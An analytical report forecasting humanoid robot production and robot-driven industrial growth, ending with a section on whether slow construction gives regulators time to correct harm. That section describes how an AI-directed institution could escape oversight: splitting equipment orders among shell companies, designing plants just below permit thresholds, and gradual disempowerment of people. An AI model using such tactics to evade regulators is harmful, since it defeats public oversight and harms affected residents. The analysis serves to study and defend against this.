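The estimate depends heavily on a production target that RoboFab is nowhere near meeting. Even at the top of the range for its present output, making 10 million humanoids would take about 250 such factories instead of 20. But RoboFab may simply lack orders, and a newer plant makes the assumption look more reasonable. The Chinese company UBTECH started production in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 in a 14,000-square-metre plant designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, or about 0.07 per square foot. UBTECH hasn't yet shown that it can make that many.

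UBTECH says its line can finish a robot every 10 minutes. At that pace, a plant running around the clock could make more than 50,000 a year if it had enough parts. Each robot also goes through more than four hours of testing, so the plant needs room to test at least 24 robots at a time to avoid slowing the line.

Demand currently looks like a tighter limit than factory space. Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* reports that analysts doubt the market can absorb even the 10,000 robots a year that the Liuzhou factory could produce. A surge in demand would change that quickly, and manufacturers would start to run out of parts.

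### Reducers and other parts

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force, while a robot's knee or elbow has to move slowly and lift a heavy limb. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre, a 100-to-1 reducer slows the rotation to 30 turns a minute and raises the torque to almost 100 newton-metres, enough to hold nearly 20 kg at the end of a half-metre arm.

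A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Dividing the world's yearly supply of a part by the number each robot needs gives a ceiling on yearly robot production, and the part with the lowest ceiling sets the limit. The table uses the relatively simple humanoid design in Denain and Rivière's study.

| Part | Humanoids per year that present supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for load-bearing joints such as the thighs | 500,000 (3 million made, 6 per robot) |
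| Cycloidal reducers, often in the elbows | 500,000 (2 million made, 4 per robot) |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as the wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | About 4.5 million |

The real limit is lower because other machines use the same parts. Making 750,000 four-legged robots a year could alone use up the supply of planetary reducers. More dexterous humanoids would also need more reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Warehouse work may not need such dexterous hands, since robots with simple grippers can already do some precise tasks.

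Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. Ten times today's supply of reducers would be enough for 5 million humanoids, but torque sensors would limit production to 1.25 million unless their makers had expanded too. The estimated limits for these other parts may be too low, because public data on their production is scarce.

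### The forecast for 2030

Given these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on time, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so the total number built by then would be smaller.

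This forecast is lower than the 10 to 30 million from past emergencies mostly because the historical calculation assumes production grows faster from the day of the shock, whereas manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Removing that year leaves two years of faster growth, and the same multipliers then give about 2.5 to 6 million, close to the result of counting factories and parts.

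That also suggests that better forecasting would help most in deciding when to build factories. If manufacturers foresaw the shock and built the factories a year early, they could be making 3.5 to 5.5 times as many robots at the end of 2030, provided that the supply of reducers kept up. But they would take the same risk as a transformer maker that builds for a boom, since the factories would stand idle if capable robots arrived late.

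The forecast assumes that human managers, engineers and workers run the whole expansion, and it largely leaves out robots that help build more robots. Production could be faster if either assumption is wrong, though Denain and Rivière expect robot labour to matter mainly after the first few waves of production.

Forecasts that don't assume a sudden leap in ability are lower. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million.

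### From delivery to useful work

After a robot leaves the factory, engineers still have to put it to work. They survey the site to see how parts arrive, where people walk and whether there is enough power. They assess what could injure someone and add fences, sensors or speed limits. Then they connect the robot to the other machines, teach it the task and correct its failures until it is reliable.

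Published measurements of how long each step takes are hard to find for industrial arms and warehouse robots. The IFR reports how many robots companies buy, including 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, but its announcements give no installation times. Its figures give a rough idea of how much installation work the world can currently handle. Putting 5 to 10 million humanoids to work each year would mean installing about 8 to 17 times as many robots as factories installed in 2025.

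Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots follow scripted or remotely controlled routines. If a robot arm always makes the same movement, engineers have to arrange the line so that each part arrives in exactly the right place. Carmakers are interested in humanoids partly because they could work in existing buildings designed for people. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that rebuilding such a plant for conventional robots often costs more than the robots themselves. A humanoid might therefore need less integration, but it has to cope with more variation, so it may take longer to become reliable.

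### Humanoid pilots

A humanoid robot called Figure 02 worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, or about 26 hours a week, and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts at an average of one every 50 seconds. It did only this task, in an area that BMW had prepared for it.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes how humanoid robots from Leju Robotics became reliable at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. The robots couldn't grip the parts steadily when they arrived. Engineers put them through about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice, adjusting the grip force and the software. After a year, 15 robots were handling more than 10 types of parts with a success rate above 98 percent.

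The robots are still slow, taking 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed arm. They also seem to have spent little of the year working. Together they handled just over 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours, but it is unclear whether that means 1,000 hours each or combined. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, it handled a part only about every 15 minutes. If the hours are combined, each robot worked for less than 70 hours.

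At a 98 percent success rate and 35 to 40 seconds per part, a robot working continuously would fail about every half hour, and a group of 15 would have a failure about every two minutes. Unless the robots can recover by themselves, someone has to stay nearby.

According to Playtech.ro's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*, a humanoid robot from Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, fitted fasteners successfully 90.2 percent of the time over three hours in March 2026. In July Xiaomi reported 98 percent on the same task, so the failure rate had fallen to about a fifth of its March level. In November the company showed humanoids sorting parts for an eight-hour shift, but it didn't disclose how many parts they sorted, how often they failed or whether people stepped in.

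Carmakers' plans suggest that moving from a pilot to regular use can take years. Hyundai tested the Atlas humanoid in October 2025 and plans to start using it in regular operation in 2028. Renault aims to move faster, from 10 humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later.

Slow robots can still be useful if they work long hours. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has proposed a measure that accounts for this, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. The measure multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Suppose a company owns 100 robots, of which 80 are active, and each active robot works 4,000 hours a year at 40 percent of a skilled worker's pace, roughly the ratio at ZhaoFeng. Together they deliver 128,000 effective hours a year, about as much as 64 skilled workers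 who work 2,000 hours each.

### Which steps AI could shorten

AI is already shortening robot training. At a plant in Seseña, Spain, the car-parts supplier Novares taught a humanoid a task in 11 minutes with 12 demonstrations, according to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*. That is far fewer than ZhaoFeng's 15,000 practice rounds, though the tasks differed. The robot then completed 200 cycles in an hour by itself, but one hour is too short to show that it could do the job for months.

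Better general skills could reduce training at each new site. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids made by the company Figure completed 56 percent of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. These are the company's own results, and a robot that fails almost half the time isn't ready for a factory, but it would need less extra training than one that starts at 9 percent. NVIDIA researchers have also automated some of the experimentation with software called ENPIRE, which runs physical robots through repeated rounds of experiments, much as AI agents experiment with computer code (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 463*).

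Software can help with surveys and integration too. Engineers simulated the whole Liuzhou factory before production began, which let them look for bottlenecks and test changes. The IFR says that easier programming and integration are already making robots cheaper to deploy. If installing a robot takes 20 hours of an engineer's time, installing 5 million a year would take about 50,000 engineers working full time. Halving those hours would allow the same engineers to install twice as many robots, even if each site waited just as long for equipment.

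Safety approval is harder to speed up. AI could draft the risk assessment and simulate possible collisions, but engineers still have to measure how far the real robot moves before it stops, and someone has to take responsibility for letting it work near people. Common standards would save more time because each site could skip some of the tests.

Robots need hours of real work to become reliable. City News Service reports that simulation alone brings a robot's software to a score of only 30 to 60, and practice at a training site brings it to about 80. ZhaoFeng's robots exceeded 98 percent only after training on data from the production line, with its oil stains, changing light and badly placed parts. Better simulation could narrow this gap, but engineers would still want to check the robots on the real line.

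If a robot completes n attempts without a failure, engineers can be about 95 percent sure that its failure rate is below 3/n, as long as the attempts are representative. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, they need 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At ZhaoFeng's pace, that takes one robot about 13 days of continuous work, or 15 robots with the same software less than a day. But a one-day test won't reveal failures caused by worn gears, summer heat or a later batch of parts.

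## Models of robots that build their own factories

The forecast of a few million humanoids a year by 2030 assumes that people build and run the robot factories. If robots could do that work, each generation would help build the next, and their number could keep doubling. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and that later doublings could take days or weeks. The one-year figure holds up reasonably well if robots can do all physical work, but there is much less support for days or weeks.

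### From directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up industry by directing human workers before robots are ready. Phone cameras and other sensors would let an AI system watch each worker, give advice and adjust the whole factory's plans. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round down to 10.

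A tenfold rise looks too high. Top firms owe some of their lead to good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the improvement twice. Doubling the workforce also won't double output if the number of drying ovens and boring machines stays the same. But according to the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objected that the estimate assumes workers' output follows a bell curve. If a few workers are far better than the rest, teaching everyone their methods would bring a larger gain.

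Next, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make other machines, until the network as a whole could reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself. Humanoids might do much of the early work because most equipment suits human hands, but specialised machines would probably take over.

Davidson and Hadshar expect very small machines eventually, perhaps working at the scale of atoms, because small things are quicker to build than large ones. In reply to a reader, Davidson accepted that industry might skip the robot stage and go straight to these machines or to small-scale biotechnology.

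### Dividing capital by output

To estimate how fast robot factories could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar first ask how long existing factories take to produce their own value. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could, in principle, pay for a copy of itself in a year. In 2022 US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value, so

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

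The published note gives both sums in billions, which must be a mistake, because *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (Binder, 2026) uses data from the same government agency and puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. Its author, Damon Binder, is a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. The note also prints the fraction upside down, but neither mistake changes the result.

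But two years is a payback time. If each new factory starts producing as soon as its owners have paid for it, growth compounds and capital doubles in 2.1 × ln 2 years, or about 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for labour. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of new capital, and robots that replace workers also cost something. They think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour. Binder's model of the whole economy gives the same result if robots are cheap. With free labour and today's working hours, the modelled economy grows at a rate of 0.61 a year. With round-the-clock operation and robots at $30,000 each, the rate is 0.79. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and the extra hours no longer make up for the cost of labour.

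Their largest adjustment has the weakest support. They suggest that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, based on the same gains in workers' and firms' productivity as before. But once robots have made labour cheap, getting more from each worker saves little, and owners instead need more output from each machine.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 3 (Binder, 2026) examines this gain from management more closely. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap and finds that this speeds up growth only modestly. Without a large gain from management, the capital method points to a doubling time of one and a half to two years, rather than the "1 year or less" that Davidson and Hadshar give.

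### Dividing a robot's price by its earnings

The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months.

Davidson and Hadshar give a price range of $30,000 to $150,000, which puts the payback time anywhere from 6 weeks to 7.5 months.

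They lengthen this estimate because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner spreads that cost over ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of it. But if the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the price of each year's robots must cover the full cost of a new set of factories.

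If the factory accounts for $20,000 of the robot's $100,000 price, a robot needs about 13 months to pay for itself and its share of a new factory. If the factory accounted for the entire price, the robot would need about two years. These results agree with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one to two years. They suggest halving that estimate because perhaps half the cost of a robot is human planning and design that AI could do for almost nothing.

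The assumption about wages is harder to defend, because ten million of these robots would do the work of 60 million people and pay for manual work would probably fall. A short payback time for robots also doesn't mean that industry can double quickly. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in about six weeks, but the economy in his model takes about a year to double because mines, steel mills and power plants have to double too. Davidson and Hadshar are right to give this method less weight than the other.

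The overall conclusion is slightly inconsistent. The main text says the first doublings would take on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". Either would be much faster than the last doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years.

### Can industry double faster than it can build a factory?

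Both methods have to allow for the time it takes to build a factory, during which it produces nothing. The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that capital (all the working factories, robots and machines) produces r times its own value in new capital each year, and that new capital starts work d years after its owners commit the money. The capital that starts work today depends on how much was working d years ago, so

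K′(t) = r·K(t − d)

where K(t) is the working capital at time t and K′(t) is how fast it is growing. If capital grows steadily at a rate g, the amount d years ago was smaller by a factor of exp(−g·d). Therefore

g = r·exp(−g·d)

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

| Yearly output as a share of capital (r) | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
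| 2 | 0.35 years | 1.15 years |

In the bottom row, delay more than triples the doubling time, but capital still doubles in less time than it takes to build one factory. Build time doesn't set a minimum doubling time because owners keep starting new factories while earlier ones are still being built. At that rate of growth, about 2.3 times as much capital is under construction as is in operation.

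Construction delays slow growth most at the start. If nothing is under construction on day one, no new factory opens for two years, and the first doubling takes two and a half years. The second takes only one year.

Binder points out that builders spend money gradually, so the average delay, d, is about half the construction time. A two-year delay in the equation therefore corresponds to a project of roughly four years.

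With a one-year delay, the manufacturing figures give a doubling time of 2.0 years instead of 1.4. The robot figures, excluding the cost of new factories, give about 9 months instead of 3.5. Davidson and Hadshar say that doubling the number of robots every five months would require building factories in weeks. By this equation, that doubling time would allow a delay of about two and a half months, or perhaps five months of construction.

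### A model with 398 industries

Manufacturers buy ore, fuel and electricity from other industries, whose mines and power plants don't appear in the $5.4 trillion. Binder includes them using US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much capital it uses.

A single hypothetical industry illustrates the method. Suppose each dollar of yearly output requires 50 cents of materials and services and 80 cents of capital, a tenth of which wears out each year. Replacing worn-out capital takes 8 cents, which leaves 42 cents for new capital. The capital stock can therefore grow at a rate of 42/80, or about 0.53 a year, and doubles in 1.3 years. Binder solves the same problem for all industries together and finds the mix that can grow fastest. Construction and machinery make up 37 percent of output in that mix, compared with 6 percent today.

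The table shows how the result changes as he adds further costs. In every row, he assumes that plants run around the clock except for maintenance and other necessary stops.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus doubled capital costs for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
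| Plus delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Construction delays matter less here than earlier sections might suggest. Without the extra mining costs, raising the average delay for buildings from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time from about 13 months to 17.

Energy supply could matter more. Binder estimates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If industry instead ran entirely on solar power and batteries at the prices he expects for 2030, the growth rate before any delay or consumption would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, a much larger drop than in the table's row for mining and fuel. This estimate assumes only four hours of battery storage, which a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers far too little for a reliable supply.

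Binder's results describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, and he finds that correcting this would take several years. During that shift, energy production would take up to about four years to double. So even with capable robots, the first doubling could be considerably slower than later ones.

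In Part 3 he estimates that redesigning production could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption. Factories without people wouldn't need offices or drivers' cabs. Owners could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is of little use to an economy that will be a billion times larger by then. But his more ambitious figures for cheaper equipment rely on limits that the AI model Claude estimated without measurements. They also assume that regulatory delays disappear and that builders routinely match the fastest times on record.

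### From a year to a week

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. In most of the industries they list, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production. For the US economy as a whole, it takes about three. They assume that the cost of robots and other machines halves after one to five doublings of production, and that halving this cost doubles the growth rate.

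If the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take 9 months. After 18 doublings, just under six years from the start, there are about 260,000 times as many robots, and the number doubles every 6 days. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, reaching that speed takes nearly ten years, and the number of robots has by then grown a billionfold.

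This calculation treats a fall in cost as an equal fall in time. Halving the price of a transformer leaves more money for other equipment, but its insulation takes just as long to dry. In the build-delay equation, lower costs raise r but don't change d. A 64-fold rise in r would cut the doubling time from a year to 6 days if there were no delay. With a six-month delay, the number of robots would still take about 8 weeks to double. When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, making capital more productive helps only a little, as Binder also notes in Part 3.

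Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how short the doubling time could get before robots ran out of energy. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each. As the number of robots grows from 100,000 to 100 trillion, the doubling time falls to a few hours on their middle learning curve and to less than a second on their fastest. No factory could build and install a robot in under a second, so the fastest curve can't be reliable that far from existing data.

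### Fruit flies, rats and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar make a biological argument that doesn't depend on learning curves. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They take this as proof that complex things with brains can reproduce that fast, and treat days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings. When a reader asked why machines couldn't outdo evolution, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. The true limit could be faster, or slower if something as simple as a fly couldn't rebuild an economy.

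A more serious objection in the same discussion is that animals eat food in which other organisms have already made most of the compounds they need. The reader estimated that an animal's raw materials require about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram, while industrial components made from rock require about 100. Davidson replied that plants make their own food, and that one plant, duckweed, also doubles within days. The reader answered that duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, and has almost no stem or roots to maintain.

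Duckweed can double rapidly without ready-made food, but that is very weak evidence of how fast anyone could double a network of steel mills, chip plants and robot factories. An engineer who commented on Part 3 of Binder's series suggests making everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes would then run about five times faster. He estimates that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. Someone would still have to design and test miniature versions of all the machines.

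### Ore, mines and experiments

The strongest criticism of the original note concerned raw materials. One reader argued that cheap robot labour would make the land, ore, energy and other inputs it needs scarce and expensive, so calculating doubling times without these limits was pointless. Davidson replied that the capital estimate already reflects the cost of resources at today's prices. He also argued that new deposits and substitutes have offset depletion in the past, so critics should explain why this would stop now.

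That is a reasonable answer for iron and aluminium, which are abundant. It is less convincing for copper, because miners already work ores with only about 0.5 percent copper. Binder estimates that an economy five times larger would need about twice as much mining capital for each ton. This would slow growth only slightly, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. He expects the steady pattern to break down at around ten times today's economy, when the remaining ores become much harder to process.

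The same critic pointed out that supply chains take time to expand. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining normally takes over ten years. Planning and permits then take 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6 years. Davidson questioned how much of this time is due to bureaucracy. He added that a three-year build wouldn't prevent robots from doubling every year, as long as builders opened eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

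The build-delay equation supports him on that point. But builders would need enough known deposits and would have to start those mines years before the demand arrived. Chip plants raise a similar problem, since Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names chip production as probably the slowest step by which AI systems could improve AI.

Solar panels also take time to produce as much energy as their manufacture used. A reader put this at one to four years and concluded that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself in less than a year. If all the energy continuously went into making new panels, the minimum doubling time would be 0.69 times as long, or about 8 months to 2.8 years. Another reader replied that nothing in physics requires future panels to take this long. That may be true, but the argument relies on better panels than those on sale today.

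A reader who thought the note too cautious argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each experiment, so costs would fall faster than past learning curves suggest. Davidson at first expected only a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would learn from 10 billion robots what people would learn from 100 billion, and after that costs would fall at the usual pace. The reader replied that less capable engineers can get stuck where better ones keep improving. Davidson then accepted that a lasting speed-up was plausible.

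Neither of them considered that experiments take time. GE Vernova, for example, is testing fuel cells for more than a year. Davidson and Hadshar do say that progress in some technologies may not speed up until more laboratories and test equipment are available.

### Why other economic models give slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year. He thinks the difference comes from whether AI automates all work or only part of it. A common economic formula shows why this matters so much. Let output be

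Y = K^(1 − s) · F^s

where K is capital that machines can make, F is everything they can't make, and s is F's share of total costs. If K grows tenfold and F stays fixed, output per unit of capital falls by a factor of 10^s.

Suppose people still do work that accounts for 60 percent of costs. After the tenfold expansion, each machine produces only a quarter as much, and the economy's doubling time is about four times as long. If robots do all the work and only land and minerals, which account for 5 percent of costs, are fixed, each machine still produces 89 percent as much, and the doubling time is only 12 percent longer.

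The formula assumes that producers can always replace a scarce input with more capital. When they can't, the input's share of costs rises as it becomes scarcer, and growth slows further. Davidson told one reader that raw materials probably limit output more than the formula implies, but he expects a richer economy to spend more on obtaining them.

This has a precedent. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research finding that land rents stayed almost flat during the Industrial Revolution while population and capital grew quickly, probably because coal and steam power replaced much of the energy that had come from farmland and forests. However, the reader debating with Davidson pointed out that shortage of land held growth back for most of human history. This reader would be surprised if resources stopped growth before the economy had grown another tenfold, but not if they stopped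 it before the economy had grown a thousandfold.

Doubling time also depends heavily on how much society saves. Davidson acknowledged in the comments that his estimates assume society reinvests everything it produces. Today it reinvests only about 20 percent, and if that continued, doubling would take five times as long. Binder's last row assumes that society reinvests a little over half. He argues that competition would push saving up, because a country or company that reinvested more would soon outgrow its rivals.

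Predicted growth also depends on whether machines do the physical production or only the research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would raise growth further, but automating research alone might not have such a large effect. If AI designs better factories but people still build and run them, the economy could therefore grow much more slowly than these robot models predict.

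## Whether slow construction leaves time to correct harm

Even in the fast robot economies that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder describe, a single factory still takes months or years to build. An AI-directed institution might settle on a harmful course in an afternoon, but it would have to wait for its transformers like everyone else. This suggests an argument that society will have time to respond, which rests on four premises:

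1. The institution needs new plant to do serious material harm.
2. New plant takes a long time to build.
3. People can notice the harm, or see it coming, during that time.
4. Regulators, courts or owners can stop the project before it is complete.

The lead times for transformers, turbines and chip plants support the claim that new industrial facilities and equipment are slow to build. The other three claims are weaker, and slow construction protects people only when all four are true of the same project.

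### Harm that needs no construction

Slow construction does not delay harms that require no new equipment. A delivery company can send a thousand lorries down a residential street as soon as it changes its routing software. A water utility can cut maintenance and an insurer can refuse valid claims without buying anything. Existing equipment can also do more harm if it is used more. A backup diesel generator that runs for 1,000 hours a year instead of 100 produces about ten times the pollution. Converting an existing factory takes longer, at 6 to 10 months for a car plant, but still leaves much less time to correct harm than building a new one.

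Some of the most serious proposed harms could advance far without new buildings. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles a few at a time, institutions lose that reason to look after people, who also lose the means to object. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and possibly without any single event that alarms anyone.

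Physical lead times would slow part of this process. A few million humanoids a year would replace only a small share of the world's manual workers, so for some years governments would still need people to grow food and repair power lines. But administration, lending and much of regulators' work run on computers, so the officials who are supposed to notice and stop harm could depend on AI systems long before robots are common.

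Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change jobs, rules and habits. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners had rearranged whole buildings around them. If AI spreads the same way, the wait for an electrical transformer is only a small part of the time society has to correct harm, and harmful uses of existing equipment will spread slowly too.

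Their argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where the law and the fear of lawsuits make people cautious. It is weaker for a delivery company whose manager already trusts the routing software. Unlike the time a transformer's insulation takes to dry, organisational delay depends on people's choices, so competition can shorten it.

### Many projects at once

If a company builds one plant and runs it for a year before starting the next, its neighbours have time to find out what the plant does to their air and water. If the company starts 50 plants on the same day and each takes two years to build, all 50 open together, and the company has paid for them before anyone can learn from running one.

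Fast growth makes this worse. In the earlier fast-growth example, owners had 2.3 times as much capital under construction as in operation, so an inspector who looked only at working plants would see less than a third of the capital they had committed.

Equipment shortages currently spread out the opening of new facilities. Fifty power plants can't all start in the same month if manufacturers deliver their turbines over five years. This protection will shrink as manufacturers expand production.

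### What people can see in advance

Large construction projects are hard to hide. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* reports that satellite images showed SpaceX had begun installing gas turbines at a data centre near Brownsville, Texas, before it had a permit. Long equipment queues also give early notice of projects, because manufacturers know who has ordered a turbine years before it arrives.

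People can see a building without knowing what it will do, though. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the state's electricity regulator asked 377 data-centre firms how much water and power they use, and only 28 answered.

An institution that wanted to avoid attention could also split its orders among several companies. A manufacturer would notice one unknown buyer asking for 20 large transformers, but might not be suspicious of ten companies that each ask for two. Regulators can add up the orders only if they know that the same people control all ten companies.

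Projects can also stay just below the threshold for closer review. TechRadar's *AI data centers are using the same Texas permit category* describes an investigation by Floodlight and The Texas Tribune into on-site power at 38 Texas data centres. One site's estimated emissions were 249.1 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, where 250 tons would have triggered stricter permitting. Another site received permission for 99.8 tons in an area with a 100-ton threshold. Estimates for more than half of the sites were just below a threshold that would have required public input and a detailed environmental review.

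The estimates may be honest, since engineers can design a plant to stay within a limit. But a planner that knew every threshold could routinely design plants this way, and residents near several of them breathe the combined pollution.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

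The same thing happens within a single construction project. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, will be worth $1.3 billion to its owner when finished, and will do $500 million of damage to its neighbours. Building it would lose $200 million overall once the damage is counted, so nobody should start.

Now suppose the neighbours discover the damage after the owner has spent $400 million that can't be recovered. Finishing the plant costs another $600 million and yields $1.3 billion. After subtracting the damage, society is $200 million better off if the plant is finished than if it is abandoned. A regulator who gives equal weight to the neighbours and the owner would now let the project go ahead, perhaps with compensation.

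In this example, stopping makes sense only until the owner has spent $200 million. If construction takes 24 months and spending is spread evenly, the owner reaches that point just before the end of month five. The time available to correct harm can therefore be much shorter than the construction time.

Slow construction also gives developers a reason to start early. Cleanview reports that Nexus Data Centers is well into building a Texas campus for Anthropic that will generate all its own power. Nexus has a permit for about 490 MW of gas engines, less than a third of the 1.6 GW planned, and has applied for a second permit to cover the rest. It has also arranged a $15 billion loan. Officials considering the second application will know that refusing it could leave a partly built campus without most of its planned power, harming its lenders and tenants.

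Harm can sometimes be corrected without demolishing the plant. If $150 million of filters would prevent the damage in the example, installing them is worthwhile at any stage, even after the plant opens. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can change later at low cost. For a power plant, that could mean leaving space to add filters.

### The Texas pause

Regulators can be slower than builders. Order 2023, the federal reform of grid connections, took about three years to show results, more than twice as long as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 took to reach a gigawatt. Texas moved faster in 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered two pauses on data centres within two months.

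On 3 August Abbott told the state's electricity regulator and ERCOT, its main grid operator, to audit all data centres in the connection process before approving any more. In his letter, Abbott (2026) cited 474 GW of connection requests, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the companies that had ignored the water and power survey. He was also running for re-election, and Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that the order came amid a public backlash against the projects.

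On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects. The table draws mainly on The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, which corrects a widely shared story that the whole freeze had ended.

| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| What stopped | ERCOT's first group study of large users, and approvals to switch on data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more | New air and stormwater permits for data-centre projects |
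| What could continue | Projects outside ERCOT's grid, and sites that generate all their own power | Work under permits that TCEQ hadn't suspended |
| Status on 28 November 2026 | No public sign that it had ended | Over by 16 November |

The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that about 50 Texas counties are outside ERCOT's region. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that, within the region, the audit's survey went to 247 data centres requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW. The survey had about 130 questions on subjects such as water, public subsidies and ownership.

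The grid pause changed the order of ERCOT's checks more than their content. Cobler reports that ERCOT had already planned to verify that projects were genuine, and the governor's order moved this work ahead of the grid study. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) notes that ERCOT didn't ask to postpone its April 2027 deadline for study results. If ERCOT meets that deadline, many projects will have lost little time. The developer Galaxy (2026) says that 830 MW it had approval for in January is still due to switch on in 2028.

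The audit's clearest result so far is the information it has collected. Only 7 percent of firms had answered the earlier survey. This time, projects that refused to answer could lose their grid connection, and 93 percent of 465 projects had replied by 5 November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. That threat probably explains much of the rise, although the two surveys went to different groups and the second had more publicity. The public will learn less than ERCOT does, because companies' individual answers remain confidential.

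ERCOT has also excluded 373 projects, with 302 GW of demand, from its first group study. The pause did not cause the exclusions, since ERCOT was going to sort the projects anyway. Many were probably speculative. The regulator's chairman had said in June that much of the requested load would never come to Texas.

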